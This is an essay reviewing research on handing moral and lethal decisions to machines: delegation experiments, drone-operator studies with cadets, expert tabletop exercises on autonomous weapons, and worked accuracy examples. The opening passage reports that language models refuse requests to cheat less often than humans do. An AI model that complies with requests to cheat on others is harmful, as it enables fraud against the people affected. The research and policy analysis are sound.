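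Participants asked language models to cheat about as often as they asked humans in the die-roll task, and only slightly more often in the tax task, where they wanted models to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0 percent. Delegating to a machine would therefore lead to more cheating mainly because the machine is less likely to refuse. An army that replaces pilots with software likewise loses people who might refuse an unlawful order.

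### Giving less with ChatGPT's help

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a necessary payment code. About 35 percent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

People who chose to involve ChatGPT gave significantly less. Selfishness is unlikely to explain the lower payments, because prosocial people, who care more about what others receive and would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. People who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

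Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition to check whether it mattered that people saw the machine as responsible. An ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. They conclude that involving the AI made it morally easier for people to keep more money.

If the same holds in war, conscientious officers may be more tempted than callous ones to involve a machine, because they have more guilt to avoid. But participants in this game gained money by acting selfishly. A drone operator usually gains nothing personally from a strike, so the operator would have to want relief from guilt for its own sake.

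### Objections to machines making moral choices

But many experiments suggest that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray found this in 2018 for driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turn out well. Hüholt and Szech, who summarise this research, say people object because they think a machine lacks a complete mind. People doubt that it can fully think and plan, or that it can feel.

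Bigman and Gray also found that people object less when a human stays involved in the decision. A military could therefore reassure the public by having an operator approve every strike, even if the operator has only seconds to consider each one.

Gogoll and Uhl, also in 2018, let observers reward people who had delegated a task. Observers gave smaller rewards to those who chose a machine than to those who chose a person, which should discourage people from delegating to machines if they care about their reputation. But a 2021 study by Feier and colleagues found that when a delegated task went badly, people punished the delegator less if a machine had done it than if a person had. A commander might therefore earn less approval for using autonomous drones but also get less blame when a strike goes wrong.

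Much of the evidence for aversion comes from people judging hypothetical cases or other people's choices. Opinions can change when people have to decide for themselves. Hüholt and Szech point out, for example, that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but would rather not ride in one. In a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional layoff, people who would be affected by the decision preferred a human to make it. Those making the decision for themselves were more willing to delegate it to AI than those making it for someone else. In interviews, people said they delegated mainly to lighten the burden of responsibility.

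### Passing on a real choice

Hüholt and Szech had participants decide whether to keep a default donation of $5, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation, which would give vitamin A to seven children. Both options reduce the risk of death for children under five. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions with real money.

Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision only to an AI, and others only to another participant, whose own choice would then also count for them. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked, and those who delegated never learned which charity received the money. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of people who decided for themselves.

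| Participants | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| About 4,800 German and American adults | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| The same adults, real donation only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| The same adults, hypothetical donation only | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People preferred the AI to another participant in every comparison, which is hard to explain if they are strongly averse to machines making moral choices. But most people delegated to neither. The other participant also had no special expertise, and people might have preferred an ethicist or an experienced aid worker to the AI.

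The study offers three kinds of evidence about difficulty. The most direct is participants' own ratings of how hard the choice was. Among the students, 9.8 percent of those who called it very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7 percent of those who called it very difficult. In the larger study, the figures were 16.8 and 41.0 percent. These figures seem to combine people who were offered an AI with people who were offered a human, so they don't show whether difficulty makes an AI especially attractive. Participants also rated the difficulty after deciding, so some who had delegated may have rated the choice as difficult in order to justify delegating it. Hüholt and Szech therefore treat the link between difficulty and delegation as a correlation.

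The researchers also tried to make the choice feel worse by having half of the students choose which of two donation vouchers the researchers would destroy, instead of which charity would get money. This made almost no difference to how many delegated to the AI, 16.2 percent compared with 17.7 percent. Delegation to another participant rose from 4.5 to 9.0 percent, but with so few delegators this could be chance. One charity got the money and the other didn't under either wording, so the change may not have made the choice much harder.

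Finally, the researchers varied whether the donation was real. When it was, delegation to the AI rose by about four percentage points, while delegation to another participant fell by about five. This is the best evidence that people delegate to a machine when a decision carries more moral weight, because the conditions were assigned at random. Participants in the hypothetical version didn't have to choose a charity even if they declined to delegate, so some people facing the real choice may have delegated to save effort, but that wouldn't explain why fewer delegated to another participant.

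The effect is also smaller than it sounds in the paper, which describes delegation to AI as 40 percent less likely when consequences are hypothetical. That number comes from comparing the change in odds for the AI with the change for the human delegate. The share of people who delegated to the AI fell by only about 13 percent, from 29.7 percent to 25.9 percent.

### Did they want to escape responsibility or get a better decision?

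Students who delegated explained why in their own words. Of the 68 who chose the AI, 44 percent thought it would decide better and 19 percent wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who chose another participant, 4 percent thought that person would decide better and 44 percent wanted to hand over responsibility.

Almost equal numbers of people handed responsibility to the AI (13) and to another participant (12). On this evidence, the AI attracted more people overall mainly because they trusted its judgement. Thirty people expected it to decide better, while only one expected that of another participant.

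Hüholt and Szech suspect that this trust is partly an excuse. People seem to have thought better of AI when they could delegate to it. In the larger study, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how well AI can make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases.

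The shift is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. So people can doubt a machine's moral judgement and still use it when the choice is theirs. This may explain why surveys find strong objections to machines making moral decisions, while a quarter or more of participants delegate such a decision.

### Belgian cadets as drone operators

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. The radar display was a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each of its 100 grey cells represented ten allied soldiers. In two thirds of the rounds, a white cell marked an enemy. The cadet could attack or hold fire.

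If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill any allies within five cells of it. In the rounds meant as moral dilemmas, 10, 20 or 30 allies were that close. Their risk of dying was 50 percent right next to the enemy and fell by ten percentage points with each cell of distance. If 20 allies were three cells away, for example, each had a 30 percent risk, so an attack would kill six of them on average, one more than would die if the cadet held fire.

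The cadets played with three levels of help. They reported how responsible they felt after each level, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Help from the software | Average responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines the area of danger | 84 | 94.1% |
| Also shows the risk to allies on a colour scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Outlines the area and recommends whether to attack | 59 | 95.8% |

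Cadets felt much less responsible when they received a recommendation, although their choices hardly changed. Even the colour scale, which gave no advice, lowered their sense of responsibility by 12 points. Cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses significantly more often with the recommendation than with the colour scale, but not significantly more often than with the outline alone. The level of help did not significantly affect how often cadets attacked.

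The dilemmas may not have been very hard morally. Allied soldiers died whichever option the cadets chose, so the cadets could decide by comparing the expected losses. Of the 15 combinations of distance and number of allies, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. Someone who only did the arithmetic would attack in about half of these rounds, and the cadets attacked in 54 percent. They also took longer over these rounds, averaging 4.6 seconds compared with 2.3 to 2.8 in the others, but this could also be explained by the time needed for the arithmetic. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the expected losses may have been too easy to calculate. An officer weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage can't decide by arithmetic in this way, because the two have no common unit.

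### What the timing of a tone can show

People may report less responsibility to sound modest or to excuse themselves. Salatino and colleagues therefore also measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action caused an outcome, in a way that is harder to fake. Their measure relies on intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when people act deliberately than when something merely happens to them.

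A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after a cadet confirmed a decision, and the cadet estimated the delay. The researchers subtracted the estimates from the true average delay of 500 milliseconds. A larger result means the delay felt shorter, which is taken as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

The difference was about 146 milliseconds in the clear-cut rounds and 119 in the dilemmas, so cadets seem to have felt less like the cause of what happened when the choice was harder. The amount of help from the software had no measurable effect. This conflicts with a 2012 flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, which found that the sense of agency fell as automation increased.

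In a second experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets' sense of agency was instead higher in dilemmas than in clear-cut rounds. Because the two results conflict, the timing measure doesn't yet establish how moral difficulty affects the sense of agency.

The second experiment compared an aggressive AI, a conservative AI and no AI. The AI's advice influenced what cadets decided in the dilemmas, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. An operator may therefore feel less responsible even when the software urges caution.

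Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) ran a third drone experiment with 36 cadets and officers, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. The scenarios included civilians and infrastructure, and participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide. Their average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. Time pressure lowered the average from 73 to 71 overall, and from 74 to 70 in the dilemmas.

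These are small changes on a 200-point scale. The researchers had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they didn't report how often anyone followed its advice. The experiment therefore shows that people under time pressure felt slightly less responsible, but it doesn't show that they left more of the decision to the machine.

In all three experiments, people reported less responsibility when a machine helped them. This could make it easier for them to hand over harder decisions later, but none of the experiments tested that. They may also have reasonably judged that some of the responsibility belongs to whoever built the software. A later section covers whether it does.

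### Advice on sacrificing soldiers or civilians

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 US military cadets who had an adviser for three months as part of a course on military strategy. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets in a command-post simulation.

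At the end of the course, the cadets faced a dilemma with five options. One would kill all the soldiers, about 6 million people, and spare all the civilians. Another would kill all the civilians, about 4 million people, and spare all the soldiers. The other three divided the deaths between the two groups.

After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets (about 48 percent) changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

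Among the 32 cadets who hadn't changed their answer after the first recommendation, only about six changed it after the second. Some of the 32 had probably already chosen to save all the civilians and couldn't move further in that direction. Still, the advice seems to have swayed about half the cadets twice and had little effect on most of the others.

Some of the changes may have had little to do with the adviser, since people sometimes change an answer when asked again, and the study had no comparison group without advice. But every change after the second recommendation favoured civilians, which would be unlikely if cadets were just answering inconsistently.

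With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points, so the similar results don't prove that robots and humans are equally persuasive. The study does show that a machine can influence a choice about who dies, even among people who object to the idea. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A cadet also wrote "He's an idiot" about a human adviser, so the objections were not limited to robots.

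It's debatable whether the cadets who changed their answers had handed over the decision. A recommendation to save the most lives is also an argument, which a cadet could think over and find convincing. Never more than 8 percent of responses said the cadet was simply following the adviser. But 28 of 30 cadets changed course again as soon as the adviser did, which suggests that many had no settled view of their own. They also couldn't check this advice by looking at a target again.

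### When only one option is left

Software can also influence a decision by limiting the options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

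Only people with a single option felt less responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Those with one option also felt they had less influence on the crash and understood the situation less well. They made better decisions in the earlier emergencies because the AI had left them only the right action. Cutting the options from six to two didn't improve decisions.

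Participants with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. An operator whose software proposes one target at a time similarly chooses between approving and rejecting. In the experiment, rejecting was useless because the drone was in trouble and needed some action. An operator who rejects a strike leaves the target alone, which is a real alternative, so the operator might feel more responsible than these participants did.

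Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the result by offering meaningless choices. For example, software could show an operator two possible strikes on the same house, and the operator might feel responsible for choosing between them without considering whether to attack the house at all.

### Who was free to delegate?

None of these studies combines soldiers, a free choice to delegate and decisions of varying moral difficulty.

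| Study | Participants | Free to hand over the decision? | Did the researchers vary its moral difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Civilians | Yes, in the second die-roll study | No |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | Civilians | They could involve an AI | No |
| Hüholt and Szech | Students and other civilians | Yes | Partly, through the wording and the use of real money |
| Salatino and colleagues, three drone experiments | Belgian cadets and officers | No | Yes, dilemmas and clear-cut cases |
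| Tossell and colleagues | US cadets | No | No |
| Faas and colleagues | Civilians | No | No |

The evidence that people are more likely to delegate harder choices comes mainly from civilians deciding about donations. It can't show what a drone operator would do if software offered to judge whether a strike was worth the civilian deaths. The stakes in war are much higher, which could make operators more or less willing to hand over the decision.

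Nobody measured whether delegation grew over time, either. Tossell's cadets worked with their advisers for three months but faced the dilemma only at the end, so they might have been just as easy to sway in the first week.

The participants in these experiments could relieve only themselves of a decision. In an army, the person who decides to delegate is often not the one who would feel the guilt. A commander who replaces piloted drones with autonomous ones relieves the pilots of the decision, whether or not they want that, and takes on responsibility for choosing a weapon that selects its own targets. A pilot might welcome the change as a way to escape guilt, but the commander could have different reasons for making it, such as a shortage of pilots.

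## What do concrete scenarios show about when delegation is acceptable?

In published exercises, experts readily accepted an autonomous gun that shoots down aircraft attacking a city, but they split over a robot that hunts one man through tunnels. They rejected armed robots guarding a military camp with no civilians nearby, because the soldiers relying on them didn't know what would make them fire. Whether delegation is acceptable therefore depends on the risk to civilians, whether a sensor can recognise the target, how long the weapon acts alone, and whether its users can predict what it will do.

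Scenarios are good for working out when delegation is acceptable, but they are less useful for predicting what an operator will do with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide.

### Changing one fact at a time

States find it hard to specify limits on autonomous weapons in the abstract because the right limit depends on the weapon and where an army uses it. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this the context-dependency problem and recommends using scenarios to address it. People describe one situation in enough detail to judge it, then change a single feature and judge it again. Each time, they can ask who decides, with what information and how much time, and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

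Suppose an officer would let software steer a drone into a marked military truck on an empty road, but objects once a bus pulls up behind the truck. The objection is then about civilians. If the officer objects instead when the drone locks on from 2 kilometres away rather than 200 metres, the objection is about how long the drone flies without supervision. If both facts changed at once, it would be unclear which one the officer objected to.

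Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues applied the same idea in their Australian experiment, in which trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot a stranger on a screen. In one setting, they combined three kinds of AI label with two objects in the stranger's hand and two kinds of clothing, which made 12 clips. In the other, they varied the stranger's gender instead of the clothing. Because the clips covered every combination, they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

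The stranger's gender made a significant difference to how well trainees did, although they had orders to fire only on hostile intent. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether trainees did better with men or with women, so only the existence of the effect is clear. Few people would name gender as a reason for shooting, so an open discussion would probably have missed the effect.

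### What experts accepted and rejected

In the largest exercise, held between September 2020 and June 2021, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research brought together 198 experts from 75 countries in six regional sessions. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes how the organisers divided an attack into five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making the final legal and risk checks, striking, and assessing the result. For each step, the experts chose between full direct control and a human in, on or off the loop.

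The experts judged each step separately, once in general terms and then for four situations in a land war. The situations differed in whether the target moved, whether it had people inside, whether the attacker knew its location, and how much danger civilians were in. Because the experts judged the steps separately, they could let software find a vehicle and still insist that a person make the final checks.

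The main result from the 198 experts is a list of factors that the level of control should depend on, including the technology, the rules of engagement, the surroundings, the law, and whether another weapon would do the job as well. The organisers had not set out to catalogue permissible uses, and they stressed that conclusions about one situation don't carry over to others.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, got clearer verdicts in June 2019, when four groups of military, legal, technical and ethics experts each discussed the same four fictional scenarios (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019, *Towards Responsible Autonomy*).

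| Scenario | What the weapon does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killerbot | A ground robot enters uncharted tunnels to find a jihadist leader by face recognition and kill him | Split |
| Testbed | An armed drone fires at a specially designed target on a Dutch range | More testing needed before deployment |
| Defend | Danish robots with lethal lasers patrol around a Dutch army camp in the Central African Republic | All groups against |
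| Back to Basic | "Umbrella" anti-aircraft guns on the rooftops of a border city fire at aircraft crossing from Russia | Consensus in favour |

The experts' verdicts on the camp and the city are the opposite of what civilian risk alone would suggest. Both weapons are defensive, but the camp has no civilians in or near it, while the city has 56,350 inhabitants. The experts rejected the Danish robots at the camp mainly because the Dutch troops had no idea what would trigger the lasers. Some thought soldiers would need years of training with such a system, while others would have settled for test reports and rules of engagement from a trusted ally.

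But the two scenarios differ in other ways too. The robots fire at people on foot, while the guns fire at aircraft. NATO has also warned Russia about the guns, and they may save thousands of lives. A better test would change the camp scenario only by having someone explain the trigger to the Dutch.

Familiarity may also have made participants more willing to accept the guns. They kept comparing Umbrella to existing air defences such as Aegis, Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, and Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal report that participants hardly discussed ethics. One group said it would be unethical not to deploy the system. Others worried that it might shoot down a civilian plane or start a war by mistake, and one group suggested marking each aircraft as a warning and firing only if the aircraft ignored it.

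The tunnel robot divided people more. Its makers claimed 99.95 percent accuracy, but only in a safe environment. Rock would block all communication once it was inside. Participants pointed out that it couldn't recognise a surrender or the leader's use of human shields. One group would have accepted some civilian deaths for such a valuable target, but never agreed on a number. Most participants thought the robot was probably the most effective and least risky option, but still had sharp concerns about using it.

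Bruun's exercise, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held in January 2024, used several variations of two invented loitering munitions, the Alpha-100, which attacked armoured vehicles, and the Beta-100, which attacked people. The participants, who included government lawyers and policy advisers from six continents, seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately belong to humans and that weapons should be banned or restricted if their users can't exercise that role. Bruun takes the role to mean reasonably anticipating and controlling what the weapon does. This is close to the Dutch objection to the Danish lasers.

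Participants disagreed about which targets, surroundings and data-processing methods to allow. Many gave ethical reasons for their limits but rarely explained them in depth, so the exercise shows more about what they object to than why.

Others may also see a strike differently from the people who approve it. *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* (Herby, 2018) describes a UN exercise in which diplomats and military advisers played fictitious states and interpreted the use of armed drones in different ways. For example, a commander might send a drone to avoid risking a pilot, while the other side might see this as an escalation.

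### Rating a weapon before buying it

Armies also need to judge a weapon before they know what situations it will be used in. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) sets out a three-step schema that a team led from the University of Zurich developed for Swiss defence procurement.

The evaluator first checks whether the system is autonomous enough for the schema to apply, by rating its energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with its surroundings, learning and mobility. A high score on any one of these is enough. The evaluator then determines whether the system is meant to harm people or destroy objects, and applies a general set of criteria to all systems and a second set to those meant to do harm.

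Each criterion gets a green, amber or red rating, or grey if it doesn't apply, and a weight. Three of the criteria show how strict the schema can be:

- **Limits in time and space.** Green requires that the user can confine the weapon to an area and a period, and intends to do both.
- **Proportionality.** Green requires guaranteed human control over every such judgement. The rating is red if these judgements are certain to arise and human control isn't guaranteed.
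- **Framing of decisions.** The rating is red if the system chooses the targets and the person can only reject them.

By the last criterion, an operator on the loop with a veto would not be enough for a good rating.

Christen and colleagues deliberately set no number of red ratings at which a weapon fails. The more red and amber ratings a weapon gets, the stronger the justification its buyer needs, but the schema doesn't provide that justification. Two governments could therefore rate the same drone identically and make opposite decisions. The schema is still useful because it identifies specific problems that a ministry has to explain if it buys a drone with six red ratings.

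Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, focus more on how decisions spread across an organisation. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) describes an urban base that suicide car bombers have attacked for months. The base installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a car within a set zone once a guard gives the order. The zone is so cramped that base personnel may be standing in it.

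The guard makes the last decision, with almost no time to think. The military organisation that chose the guns and the base commander who authorised them for a particular zone both had much more time. Heijnen and colleagues propose, without giving a verdict on the guns, that regulators, designers, developers and users keep sharing what they learn, so that a near miss at the gate can lead to a smaller zone or a different gun.

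The Dutch ELSA Lab Defence, named for the ethical, legal and societal aspects it studies, works on a similar problem. It is developing a method for analysing military AI, including uncrewed aircraft, in context, according to Leiden University, which lists the project as running from 2022 to 2027. Its use cases include non-lethal autonomous robots and early-warning systems against cognitive warfare, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Human-centred AI for an inclusive society*. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* calls for regulatory authorities that give advice tailored to each case, and the lab doesn't expect to produce standard answers.

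### Four constructed examples

The following four cases are invented. The distances, speeds and numbers are assumptions chosen to be plausible for drones like those used in Ukraine. Each case begins with the same four questions.

| | Interceptors against drones | Radar hunter in the desert | Lost link over a town | Possible surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Software assigns and launches; people set the zone | Staff choose the signal, a commander the area; software picks the radar | The operator, until the link fails; then whatever engineers programmed | The pilot |
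| On what information? | Radar track, speed, height | A radio signal, with no picture | Video until the link fails, then the drone's own camera | A shaky, delayed video |
| In how much time? | Seconds per drone in a large raid | Hours before launch, none after | Seconds | About three seconds |
| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, while the link holds | Only built-in limits can | Not after the link fails | Yes, while the link holds |

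### Interceptors against incoming drones

Twenty attack drones approach a power station at night at 180 km/h. Radar picks them up 20 kilometres out, and the defenders want to hit them at least 5 kilometres from the station, over fields. The drones take five minutes to cover the 15 kilometres in between. An interceptor needs one of those minutes to reach its target, which leaves four minutes for decisions.

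A person could easily check one drone in four minutes, but twenty drones would leave only 12 seconds for each. A single jet-powered drone at 750 km/h covers the 15 kilometres in 72 seconds and also leaves only 12 seconds for the check. If the defenders have closed the airspace, letting software launch the interceptors seems acceptable, because the targets have no crew and a mistaken launch will usually waste only an interceptor.

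If a rescue helicopter is also flying low and slowly near the station, it may look more like a drone on radar than an airliner does, and a mistake would kill its crew. The defenders could ground the helicopter, or require a person to confirm every slow target and accept that a few drones may get through.

If defenders have to intercept an attack drone over a suburb instead of fields, the wreckage may kill people whom the drone would not have killed. Whether to accept that risk is a proportionality judgement, but the defenders can make much of that judgement before the raid by marking the neighbourhoods over which interceptors may not strike, so that the software can follow the map without having to weigh lives.

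### A loitering munition hunting radars

A commander sends a drone like the Harpy to search 400 square kilometres of desert for two hours. The drone attacks only one type of military radar. A reconnaissance flight that morning found no houses, tents or roads in the area.

The software will choose which radar to hit, but the commander has good reason to think that any radar it finds will be a lawful target with no civilians nearby. The radar's crew may die, as they might if a piloted aircraft attacked. Few scenarios could be more favourable to delegating an attack on a crewed target.

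Small changes to the empty desert scenario can make delegation unacceptable, even if the software works just as well. If the drone searches for two days instead of two hours, the morning's reconnaissance goes out of date, and herders may have camped beside the radar. If the enemy moves the radar next to a clinic, the signal stays the same and the drone still attacks. If the stored signal also matches a civilian weather radar, the drone may attack that too.

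The commander can therefore reduce the danger without better software, by shortening the search or shrinking the area. Either change would improve the weapon's rating on the Zurich criterion for time and space. Another Zurich criterion has no colour that fits an empty desert. It gives weapons used on land a red rating, on the assumption of heavy non-military traffic, and weapons used in the air or under water a green one.

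### A lost link over a town

An operator is flying a drone towards a tank that has stopped beside an ambulance in a town. Then jamming cuts the link.

A drone that loses contact with its operator doesn't have to attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a military drone starts a countdown, flies to a preset area if the link hasn't returned, circles there, and then goes home or makes a controlled crash. A more autonomous drone might choose the crash site itself, away from people and buildings. A small FPV drone may not have enough battery to do either, in which case its designers have to decide where an aircraft carrying explosives should come down.

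Suppose a drone loses its link to its operator while attacking a tank that has an ambulance nearby. It matters a great deal whether the operator had already marked the tank. If so, a person saw the ambulance and decided, rightly or wrongly, to go ahead. The software only has to steer, although it won't detect medics who start carrying a stretcher past the tank. If the operator hadn't marked anything, the software would have to identify the tank and also decide whether the ambulance is a reason to hold back.

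More information could change what a careful person would do here. A tank that is shelling an apartment block may justify more risk to others than one that has run out of fuel. The ambulance may be empty or carrying three wounded people. A camera might not show any of this, so the safest rule for a drone that hasn't received a target is to leave.

### When 95 percent accuracy means a coin toss

An army might be tempted to let the drone continue if its software were very accurate. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95 percent of military vehicles and 95 percent of civilian ones, and that 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in and around the town are military.

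On average, the software correctly flags 95 percent of the 50 military vehicles, or 47.5, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 civilian vehicles, also 47.5. The manufacturer can honestly advertise 95 percent accuracy, even though half of the about 95 vehicles flagged are civilian.

This happens because civilian vehicles are so common that a small share of them equals nearly all the military ones. The general formula is:

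civilian share of flags = (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate) / (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate + military vehicles × detection rate)

In open country near the front, perhaps 900 of 1,000 vehicles are military. The same software flags 855 of those and only five civilian vehicles.

A human reviewer improves both results. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 percent of the false alarms and never rejects a real military vehicle.

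| | Town | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian vehicles | 50 and 950 | 900 and 100 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 47.5 | 855 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 47.5 | 5 |
| Civilian share of flags | 50% | 0.6% |
| Civilian vehicles left after review | 9.5 | 1 |
| Civilian share after review | 16.7% | 0.1% |

In the town, the reviewer lowers the civilian share of targets from one in two to one in six. An army that attacked every approved vehicle would still hit nine or ten civilian ones. When jamming cuts the link, the drone loses its reviewer and the share returns to one in two.

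The assumed 80 percent may be too high, given how often people missed a machine's mistakes in the experiments on machine advice. A reviewer also sees much the same picture as the software, so if a farm truck under a tarpaulin fools the software, it may fool the reviewer too.

The army could instead raise the software's confidence threshold for flagging a vehicle. Suppose this lowers the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent, but the software finds only 70 percent of the military vehicles. It then flags 35 military and 9.5 civilian vehicles in the town, so 21 percent of the flags are civilian. It also misses 15 military vehicles instead of two or three.

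Without a reviewer, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 2,000 to bring the civilian share in the town below 1 percent. That is an accuracy of 99.95 percent on civilian vehicles, the same figure the makers of the tunnel robot claimed for faces. If 40 other people were in the tunnels, the robot would on average mistake 0.02 of them for the leader. But if the intelligence was wrong and the leader wasn't there, anyone it killed would be the wrong person.

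All these figures depend on the software working equally well in both places, which is unlikely given mud, smoke and camouflage. They also concern only identification, not what to do about the ambulance.

### A soldier who may be surrendering

An FPV drone dives at a soldier at 100 km/h. When it is 150 metres away, 5.4 seconds from impact, he drops his rifle and raises one arm. His other arm is out of sight. If the video arrives two seconds late, the pilot has 3.4 seconds to understand the gesture and turn the drone away.

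The pilot may get this wrong, but can at least try. If software had instead locked on to the soldier at 500 metres and jamming had then cut the link, nothing he did in the last 18 seconds could have saved him unless the software could recognise a surrender.

Armies fire artillery shells at soldiers all the time, and a shell in flight can't respond to a surrender either. The comparison with the drone seems fair for the last second or two of its flight. It is less convincing over 18 seconds, because the drone has a camera pointed at the man throughout and could still turn away, yet the attacker has chosen a weapon that can't respond if he surrenders.

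The result changes with the type of drone. A bomber drone hovering 80 metres above the soldier can wait a minute while the pilot looks for the soldier's other hand. Waiting loses the surprise and uses some battery, and the soldier might run or shoot in that time. The pilot of the diving drone has only three seconds because of the weapon the army chose, not because of anything the soldier did.

An army could let software lock on to vehicles but never to people. That would prevent the worst version of this case and would fit Bruun's distinction between the Alpha-100 and the Beta-100. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since a tank crew can climb out with their hands up while a drone is on its way.

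### What scenarios leave out

Scenario writers choose the facts, and those facts can push readers towards an answer. The officer in the tunnel case probably has only one chance to catch the leader, no contact with the robot and no time to discuss alternatives with headquarters. A real officer might post soldiers at the tunnel exits and wait. In the camp scenario, many participants preferred an option that wasn't offered, a partly autonomous swarm with soldiers responding to any threat. Some facts are wrong. The Umbrella scenario places the border city of Narva in Lithuania, but it is in Estonia.

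Sponsors can also influence the facts of a scenario. For an Australian defence project, a fiction writer received notes on the technology she could use and the kinds of situations where it might appear. The University of Queensland's *WhatIF Lab* describes these notes as a list of boxes to tick in every story. Such stories can cover responsibility, trust and law thoroughly, but they are unlikely to include a problem that nobody thought to list.

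Real operators also know less than the reader of the town example, who is told that there is a tank and an ambulance. The operator sees two shapes, one of which may be an ambulance. Nobody at the front can look up how many of the vehicles nearby are military, and a wrong guess about that can matter more than the accuracy of the software. The UN exercises of 2020 and 2021 left out decision support systems used for planning. A scenario that begins with a correctly described target would not have exposed the error behind the strike on the school in Minab, because the target description was wrong.

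Finally, people may not do what they say they would do. An expert in a conference room isn't tired or frightened and hasn't lost a friend that morning. Even the Australian trainees, who had to click to shoot, complained that the clips lacked urgency, reused the same actors and made the enemy too obvious. The clips were also too short to tire anyone, while a real watch can last for hours.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making later experiments harder, with ambiguous scenes, concealed hostile behaviour and software that is right about 80 percent of the time. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand which decisions they would leave to the software, then compare their answers with what they do when the picture is unclear and time is short.

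## Can it be right to let a drone decide whom to kill?

The best argument for letting a drone choose its targets is that it might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Better software would strengthen that argument, but even software that never made a mistake would not answer the best objection, which is that nobody should be killed unless another person has decided on that death.

### Would machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

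Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks they could. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), doesn't claim that a robot will ever behave perfectly in battle, only that it could behave better than soldiers do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training.
2. They do so partly out of fear, anger, revenge and confusion, which a machine need not have.
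3. A machine could one day distinguish fighters from civilians at least as well as soldiers can.
4. Therefore autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths, and armies have good reason to develop them.

Arkin's most convincing point is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may shoot because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, and if the car does contain a bomb, the army loses a machine. The robot may therefore have less need to kill.

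Arkin bases the first premise on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

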